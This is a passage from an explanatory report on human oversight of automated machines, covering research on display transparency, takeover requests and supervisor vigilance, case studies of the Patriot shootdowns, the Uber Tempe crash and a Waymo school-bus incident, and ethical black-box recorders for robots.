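In a third experiment, a single automated system ran the whole plant, and two extra screens showed its activities. The operators' situation awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate screens distracted them. This is a reason to put Robot 4's status beside its icon on the hospital operator's floor plan rather than in a separate window.

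In one study of drone missions, people with the more transparent display did better on tests of their knowledge of the situation but did not rate their own situation awareness any higher. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the ratings may measure confidence more than awareness. A display could also make people feel better informed without improving their knowledge, so a manufacturer that only surveys its operators has not shown that they understand the machine.

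Only two of the 17 studies found that extra information increased workload. In one, people took longer glances at the display. In the other, they had more text to read while supervising a robot on a track.

The review urges some caution. Twelve studies used students or other non-experts. Four used people experienced in the task, but two of those four tested ordinary drivers. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

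### Later analyses and the problem of wrong advice

Two analyses from 2023 reached different conclusions. One was *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, it covered 89 experiments and found that transparency reduced errors, sped up work and improved situation awareness, but could also lead people to rely too much on the machine when it was wrong.

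Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. A combined analysis of ten experiments that each added one type of information to a display did not show that transparency improves performance on average. Rajabiyazdi concluded that there is "little evidence" that transparency works as a general principle.

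These findings are compatible. Sargent and colleagues found benefits across a large and varied collection, while Rajabiyazdi asked whether a designer can expect a benefit from adding one more item to a new display. Ten varied experiments may also be too few to detect a modest effect. Neither analysis supports the assumption that more transparency is always better. Bhaskara's review for Australia's defence science agency also found that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

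The more serious disagreement with the 2022 review is over wrong advice. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined six of their own experiments. In each, software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, and people then chose between them. With the more transparent display, people accepted more of the right recommendations, decided faster and reported less workload. But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the software overall.

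A display can contain evidence of an error without making the error easy to find. In experiments from 2025, a transparent display used bar charts to show which factors the software had considered. If the software had overlooked rain on one vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but was missing from the chart. To notice the mistake, people had to compare the two within about half a minute.

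Other experiments suggest that people sometimes accept a stated reason instead of checking. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* that greater transparency made people check the software less without making their decisions more accurate. They count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time. That would be true for routine deliveries, but not in the rare case where checking would have prevented an accident. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* in which compliance doubled when people saw why software recommended rerouting a drone. Whether that was an improvement depends on how often the software was right.

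Telling people to be careful does not seem to solve the problem. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, whenever participants' trust appeared inappropriate, the system told them to take their time and check the display, but this did not make their decisions more accurate.

### Mode indicators

A mode indicator shows who is in control. Lyons recommends showing which tasks the robot and the person are each responsible for, and how much autonomy the robot currently has. If Robot 4 steers itself but relies on the operator to approve every lift journey, the indicator should display "Driving itself; you approve lifts", because "Automatic" would be too vague.

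If the interface doesn't show clearly whether the operator or the robot is responsible for a task, each may wait for the other. The robot might stand outside a lift, for example, while the operator assumes it will call one. After an accident, it would also be harder to decide whether the operator had neglected the task or never knew it was theirs.

The nuclear experiments support placing this status information next to whatever it describes. The indicator should also show the robot's actual state, not the last command. If the operator selects manual control but the signal fails to arrive, a label that changes as soon as they click will wrongly show that they have control.

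### Uncertainty displays

Percentages show uncertainty compactly, but people misread them, especially near 0 and 100. Chen and colleagues point out that an increase from 95% to 99% looks small, yet the odds of success rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Failures fall from one in 20 to one in 100. They recommend ranges and graphics instead of single numbers, and special training in reading extreme values.

They also cite an air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues (2013), in which colours and symbols showed the range of uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading. This worked better than showing the software's probability estimate, with or without the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not make people significantly more accurate.

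An overall confidence rating may mainly change how readily people agree with a machine's advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, software gave advice with lower or higher confidence.

| Displayed confidence | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Time to a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 87% | 26% | 12.0 seconds |
| Higher | 91% | 36% | 10.3 seconds |

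People were about equally able to tell right advice from wrong in both cases, scoring 1.87 and 1.80 on a standard measure of sensitivity. They agreed more often when the software appeared confident. That is reasonable if confident advice is usually right, but it also makes them more likely to accept confident advice that is wrong.

Showing uncertainty can still help with some tasks. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experiment in which students chose between plans for defending a military base. The students performed best when the display included the software's uncertainty, although they took longer to respond. In another experiment, people watched for threats while monitoring a robot that carried a squad's supplies. Showing them predictions helped them understand the robot and foresee what it would do, but adding uncertainty information did not help further.

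The hospital operator would probably find "gap between 0.6 and 1.1 metres" more useful than "70% confident", because the range shows which measurement is uncertain. The operator can then check that measurement against a floor plan or a corridor camera.

### Requests to take over

A machine that needs a person to take control should alert them early enough for them to understand the situation and decide what to do. In the experiment on confidence ratings, people took about 11 seconds to reach a correct decision. This is only a rough guide, because they were choosing between vehicles rather than taking the controls. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 22 metres in that time, so if it detects an obstacle five metres away, it should stop by itself and then ask for help.

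Showing supervisors more detail does not make up for requesting their decision late. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide whether to accept software's advice. With 12 seconds, they made less accurate decisions and reported more workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy in general but did not remove the harm from time pressure. To give its supervisor 25 seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres per second would have to send its request 50 metres before the point where it needs the decision.

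Robot 4 could request help in stages as it approaches the ward. At 50 metres, it could silently display "May need help at the ward door". If the problem remained at 20 metres, it could sound an alert and open the camera view. If nobody had responded by the time it reached the door, it would stop clear of the doorway and keep requesting help. The early notice gives the operator time to finish another task, and because the robot stops by default, safety does not depend on a reply.

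The request should also specify which part of the job the person must take over. In two of the drone studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the aircraft sent operators messages about what it could and could not do, such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Operators had better situation awareness and reported less workload, and there was some evidence that they began evasive manoeuvres sooner.

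### Stop and override controls

A stop button is the simplest form of directability, but distance limits what a remote one can do. If the operator needs one second to react and the signal takes half a second to arrive, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres before it starts to brake. An operator could use the button to keep Robot 4 out of a corridor where someone has fallen, but it would be too slow to protect a visitor who steps back into the robot's path, so the robot has to brake on its own in that case.

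The operator also needs to know what stopping will do. A robot that halts in a lift doorway may block a patient's bed, so the screen could offer both "Stop now" and "Stop at the next clear space". It should then confirm that the wheels have stopped, not just that it sent the command.

An override lets the operator replace a decision while the robot continues working. It is most useful when it corrects the assumption behind the decision. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the example of software that bases a plan on three constraints. An operator who knows from other information that one of them is unimportant can tell the software to ignore it and plan again. Similarly, the hospital operator could mark the ward doorway as 1.1 metres wide. If the operator can only press "Go", the robot will stop there again on its next trip.

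But such a correction can introduce a new error. If a trolley really is blocking half the doorway, the robot's measurement would be right and the operator's figure of 1.1 metres would be wrong. The override should therefore apply to the planned route but leave collision avoidance on.

People may fail to override a machine's mistakes even when doing so is easy. In the experiment on confidence ratings, people could reject the software's advice simply by choosing the other vehicle, but they accepted more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations.

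### More information, the same attention

Each item on a display takes time to read. Suppose the operator checks the six robots in turn, spending five seconds on each, and so returns to each robot every 30 seconds. If reading a line of reasoning adds three seconds per robot, the interval rises to 48 seconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second could travel 96 metres between checks instead of 60. The extra line is worthwhile only if it helps the operator catch more problems than they miss by checking less often.

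Adding even a little detail to an explanation can cancel its benefit. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while software suggested changes of route. Some people saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and some saw the reason and the age of the information, such as "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". Adding the reason improved people's choices and made them less likely to accept suggestions uncritically. People who also saw the age did about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet reported more trust than those who saw the reason without the age. The age was relevant, since fog can clear in an hour, but people may not have known how to interpret it.

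One response is to show detail only when the operator asks for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using software that was right 80% of the time. Participants completed some missions with a basic display, some with a detailed one and some with a choice between the two. When they had the choice in the first experiment, participants used the detailed display on 39% of missions, and 16% of participants never used it. In the second experiment, those figures were 43% and 24%.

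Letting people choose the display did not make them significantly better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones than either fixed display did. In the first experiment, they chose the detailed display more often for missions they expected to be difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more money. This suggests that people ask for detail when they feel unsure, so they may not ask for it when a mission looks easy but the recommendation is wrong.

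Another option is for the interface to show more detail when the machine's measurements are uncertain. The operator would then not have to read about five robots that are driving normally. But this works only if the software detects the uncertainty. If Robot 4's software treats the 0.7-metre measurement as certain, the display will stay simple when the operator needs to see the figure.

The hospital could instead set the display to expand when two independent sources disagree. The floor plan gives the ward doorway as 1.1 metres and the camera measures 0.7, so the screen would show both figures and the camera image, even if the robot had assigned high confidence to its measurement. The operator would have only two numbers to compare. This method would not help where the hospital has no second source, as with a temporary barrier that is missing from the floor plan.

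## Why do human supervisors still let failures through?

A display helps only if somebody is paying attention to it and has time to act. Suppose the hospital operator has watched Robot 4 drive along the same corridor 2,000 times without trouble. On the next trip, the robot fails to detect a patient's drip stand because its camera is dirty. The stand is visible on the operator's screen for several seconds, but the operator does nothing and the robot knocks it over.

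### How supervision breaks down

People find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. This decline, which psychologists call a loss of vigilance, could make the operator overlook the drip stand even while looking at the screen.

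The operator may also check the screen too rarely because the robot has always managed by itself, a problem known as automation complacency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The board concludes that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

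People who are not controlling a machine also lose track of the situation, which researchers call being out of the loop. A porter pushing a trolley knows how fast it is moving and who has just stepped aside for it, but an operator who suddenly takes over Robot 4 has to work this out from the screen. The operator may also get worse at driving over the months, because they practise only in emergencies.

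Even an attentive operator can run out of time, because the robot keeps moving while they notice a drip stand, realise that the robot has not detected it and reach for the stop button.

Complacency leads to a paradox: the more reliable a machine becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to catch the failures that remain. The number of failures that get through is:

Failures that get through = failures × share that the supervisor misses

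Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of these mistakes, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the robot ten times as reliable. If the supervisor still caught 90% of its mistakes, one would get through every 100,000 hours. But if the supervisor has relaxed and now catches only 20%, one gets through every 12,500 hours, an interval just a quarter longer than before the improvement.

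An unreliable robot would be no safer, and the hospital might remove other safeguards because it assumes the supervisor is as alert as ever.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at threats. According to an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), it was one of the first US battlefield weapons that could use lethal force with little human oversight. The crew decide whether to fire in its semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it can fire unless they intervene.

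US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The first of these aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's account of what happened:

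1. Before take-off, ground crew tested the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which automatically answers coded radio queries. It was working.
2. The equipment later developed a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit may not have displayed. The navigator checked the switches, which were in the correct positions.
3. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming directly at them.
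4. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply.
5. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

The displays misled both the airmen and the Patriot crew. The airmen had no indication that their IFF equipment had failed, and the Patriot crew saw a missile symbol where there was an aircraft. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew could not tell from the symbol alone how weak the match was.

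The symbol also made waiting seem more dangerous than firing, and the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A better display might have shown the grounds for the classification, such as "descending, no IFF reply", alongside the approach route to the nearby airbase. The crew also needed information from outside their own radar, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered it likely that a wider view of the airspace would have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

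According to The Register (2004), the second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier on 2 April. Patriot shot down the jet, killing White. Hawley reports that the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and its displays poorly suited to the conditions. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the software had misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols on crews' screens would have been friendly aircraft. A crew told that the software classified 99.99% of friendly flights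 correctly might not expect such a high share of false missiles.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, investigated the Patriot shootdowns after a general complained of operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". He traced the problem to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers had not fully fixed the fault and trainers had not taught crews about it. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the army often put inexperienced people in key positions. As engineers added automation over 25 years, the crew's job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but their training was not updated for the new job.

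The crews' trust came partly from their army training. Hawley notes that the operators did, in one sense, what that training had prepared them to do. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

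The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic design. If the symbol had represented a real missile, a crew that waited for more evidence might have died.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

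| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Alerts to the operator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | None | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | None | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary and then moving along the next lane | None | Looking down |
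| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | None | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; detects an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | None | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Starts a plan to slow down gradually | Alarm sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | | Steers left |

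The software detected Herzberg early enough but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

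The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

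The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but for the last 19 minutes nothing on it required the operator to act, so it gave her no reason to look up. She did respond to alarms. When the system warned her earlier in the trip that it was disengaging, she took control three seconds later. The car needed another 2.1 seconds to stop, so at that pace she would have needed an alarm about five seconds before impact. By then, the software had detected only an unknown object beside the car's path. Operators would soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounded for every such object.

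Braking by default would probably have helped more than a better display. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled in autonomous mode because the radars of the Volvo and Uber systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track, where a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

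The car also had a camera that recorded the operator, but nothing alerted her or her supervisor when she looked away. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to the supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Such a system might have exposed the operator's inattention long before the crash.

Uber's management had also made supervision harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made recording easier and helped to justify giving both jobs to one person. Uber made the change so it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Uber's test division also had no separate safety department or formal safety plan.

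Watching television was a breach of the rules as well as a lapse in attention, but Uber had reason to know that such breaches happened. In the 11 months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators violating its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the videos. It had never disciplined this operator, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a reward for good performance.

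The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Some scholars call people in her position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a wider failure.

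Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' job would be, according to Streetsblog USA. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres per hour. Uber told the NTSB that, in a simulation of the crash, its newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

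### The school bus in Austin, 2026

In Tempe, the operator was supposed to watch the road throughout the trip. Waymo's driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, but when their software cannot resolve a situation, they can contact remote assistance staff, who answer the vehicle's questions or give it directions. These staff have not been following the trip, so they start out of the loop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened to one of these taxis in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026:

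1. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and wait.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
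5. Another car passed the bus.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not give the agent's reasons, the images they saw or the time they had to answer. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or assumed from the passing traffic that the bus was not signalling.

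The wording of the question could have contributed. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean either "This is not a school bus" or "This is a school bus, but its signals are off". It also presented the task as classifying an object, without mentioning what the car would do with the answer. An agent who saw "If you answer No, the car will drive past a bus that may be loading children" might have looked again.

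Waymo could have asked the agent separately whether the vehicle was a school bus, whether its red lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out, with a close-up image for each question. It could also have required a second agent to confirm any answer that would send the car past a possible school bus. The safest default would be for the car to stay where it was until both its cameras and an agent confirmed that the signals were off.

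Staying still can also cause harm. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes hundreds of Waymo cars stalling at junctions during a blackout in San Francisco and blocking emergency vehicles. But a mistaken "No" could kill a child, whereas waiting unnecessarily for a school bus does little harm because the bus usually finishes loading within a minute or two.

Waymo cars had passed school buses before. In October 2025, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after media reports of a similar case (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. It explained that a car would stop for a bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then move off to get out of the way (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*,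 2025). The problem appeared after an August update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.

Waymo said it had installed a fix in every affected car by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on 12 January. The recall report describes a software fault and does not mention remote assistance. Someone at the roadside could not tell whether a car moved off because of this fault or because an agent had answered "No". But changing the software's priorities would not prevent an agent's mistake.

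Waymo said in December that a software update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The Austin school district disagreed, reporting five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were arriving or leaving, and Waymo refused. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. Even if correct, that figure does not show how well the cars behave around school buses.

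Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, so human drivers set a low standard. Even so, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo committed school-bus violations at perhaps ten times the human rate. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, asks who should decide when a company must suspend service and how outsiders can tell whether a claimed fix has worked.

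In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

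The query leaves open whether the fix failed. Some of the later incidents may have had other causes, including wrong answers from agents, and NHTSA says it will investigate them. The absence of citations doesn't prove that the fix worked, because a car can be cited only if police or a camera catch it.

Senator Edward Markey wrote to Waymo and six other companies to investigate their remote assistance. School Bus Fleet reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Markey found that Waymo was the only one using remote staff overseas and that a substantial share of its remote staff had no US driving licence. Communication delays between vehicles and staff varied widely, and each company set its own limit for a safe delay. Peña told a Senate hearing that Waymo uses remote staff when a car meets a situation it cannot handle on its own.

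Markey called for urgent federal regulation and said he was drafting legislation. Licensing might help, since agents need to know the traffic laws. But the agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake. The number of interventions may matter more. If agents answered one question in 1,000 wrongly, a fleet with 100 questions a day would get a wrong answer about every ten days, while one with 10,000 would get ten wrong answers a day.

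### When can a person be a safeguard?

Only the Tempe case fits the common idea of a human safeguard as someone who steps in when a machine is about to do harm.

| Case | Time available | What prompted the person | Likely result if they did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | About one minute | A missile symbol coming directly at the crew | The software would have reclassified the aircraft |
| Tempe | Two to four seconds for an attentive operator | Nothing until 0.2 seconds before impact | The car would have hit the pedestrian |
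| Austin | Unknown, but the car had already stopped | A yes-or-no question about a bus | The car would have kept waiting |

In the Tornado and Austin cases, a person's response allowed the harmful or dangerous action to go ahead, so requiring human approval would not have prevented either one. The Patriot crew had little information beyond what their own system gave them, so they had little basis for correcting it. The Waymo agent may have had good enough images to answer correctly, but one wrong answer was enough to make the car drive on after it had rightly stopped.

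Supervisors are more likely to prevent harm if they have information the machine lacks and enough time to use it. It also helps if the machine stays safe until they respond, as Robot 4 does when it waits outside a ward.

A company that still relies on people to catch failures should measure how many they catch. The hospital could occasionally show its operator a simulated fault during an ordinary shift while the real robot drives safely. If operators caught 12 of 20 such faults, the hospital should plan for them to miss about 40% of real ones. The real miss rate could be higher, because operators who expect a test may watch more closely.

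## What must a machine record so that a failure can be reconstructed?

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's test car had stored what its software detected and planned. A hospital robot might not keep such a record. If it stored only its position and battery level, nobody could tell whether it failed to detect the visitor by the lifts or detected her and braked too late.

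### A flight recorder for robots

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry an equivalent that continuously records sensor readings and the robot's internal status. They argued that it would help investigators discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so help establish who is responsible. They called the recorder "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to put robots among people without one.

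*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The standard is free to use and divides the stored data into three types of record.

| Record | Number stored | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name and manufacturer, the name and contact details of a responsible person, and the recorder's version |
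| Data data | One | How many robot data records there are, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data | As many as fit | What the robot sensed, decided and did |

Robot data records can include the battery level, sensor readings, camera stills, sound clips, commands from users and the robot's replies. For each motor, separate fields record the movement the software commanded and the movement that followed. If a robot failed to stop, comparing the two shows whether the software never sent a brake command or the brakes didn't respond. Another field holds a code for the robot's decision and, if available, a reason. In the draft's example, the decision is to turn left and the reason is "obstacle detected".

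Every record has a date and time. A separate field holds the time from the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data first.

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder should not affect how the robot moves. Winfield and colleagues also hope the recorder will help robots answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own record.

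The draft standard has two weaknesses as a basis for investigating accidents. First, all the fields for what the robot sensed, decided and did are optional, so a manufacturer could follow the standard and still store very little. Second, it suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors only every two seconds, and camera images every ten seconds or less often. A robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 4 metres between recorded sensor readings and at least 20 metres between saved images.

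### Reading the hospital robot's log

Suppose the hospital robot's recorder stores ten records a second. The table shows five invented records from the accident by the lifts, with plain words in place of the standard's codes.

| Time | Distance to object | Speed demanded | Speed measured | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32:07.0 | 1.20 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | Continue: bed moving away |
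| 14:32:07.5 | 0.45 m | 0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | Stop: obstacle ahead |
| 14:32:07.9 | 0.01 m | 0 m/s | 0.7 m/s | Stop: obstacle ahead |
| 14:32:08.2 | 0.00 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | Stay stopped: touch sensor pressed |
| 14:32:19.2 | None detected | 1.0 m/s | 0 m/s | Continue: path clear |

The sensors measured something 1.2 metres ahead, and the corridor camera could confirm that it was the visitor and not the bed. The brakes worked, because the robot slowed by 0.8 metres per second in the 0.4 seconds after the software demanded a stop. That is a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, from which an investigator can calculate the distance the robot needed:

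Stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres

When the software commanded a stop, only 0.45 metres remained. If the command had come half a second earlier, the robot would have stopped 0.64 metres short of the visitor, provided she stood still. The investigator can therefore rule out the brakes and look into why the software kept the robot moving. The last record also raises the question of why the robot was allowed to leave after its touch sensor registered a collision.

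With the draft's two-second interval, at most one of the first four records would exist. The investigator might then know that the robot had been moving normally and later stood still, but not when it tried to brake.

The logged reason, "Bed moving away", suggests that the software mistook the visitor for part of the bed. But if a neural network wrote it, the stated reason may have had little to do with the movement.

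### Testing the recorder in staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's proposal led to RoboTIPS, a British research project that staged robot accidents and had people investigate them. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes the original plan, in which an actor would play an 85-year-old woman who had fallen at home. Volunteers playing a neighbour and a paramedic would find her without knowing what had happened. Investigators would then have one day to work out the cause from the witnesses' statements and the robot's data.

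The RoboTIPS project staged an accident with a care robot called Pepper in July 2022. According to the project, two investigators examined the scene, the witnesses and the logs, and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023 the project investigated an imagined case in which a girl became emotionally dependent on a robot dog and a computer virus changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators again found the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

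*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of one of these tests. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears, in this case to help lift boxes in a warehouse. It is less autonomous than a delivery robot, but the investigation raised many of the same problems.

In the story, a worker called Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then ignores his manager's advice to take a break and keeps working without a supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him out. He later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. His manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

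The exoskeleton's recorder stored 12 values a second. Six described the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. The other six came from muscle sensors and the decisions based on their readings, but because of a fault that day, the recorder received no muscle-sensor data.

The investigators could largely tell from the log why the box fell. Every value dropped to zero at the time of the accident, which they took as clear evidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected it. The finding supported Paul's account over his manager's, although Paul had also broken safety rules by working alone.

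The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. Without the muscle data, the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion.

Even the zeros were ambiguous, because a broken recorder could also have produced them. The investigators therefore suggested a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. This would distinguish a robot failure from a recorder failure only if the recorder had its own power supply, so that it could keep recording that the robot's heartbeat had stopped.

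The investigators found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to interpret and wanted software to plot or replay it. They also thought they should have read the log before interviewing the witnesses, so they could ask better questions. But they warned that starting with a log is risky, because it can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

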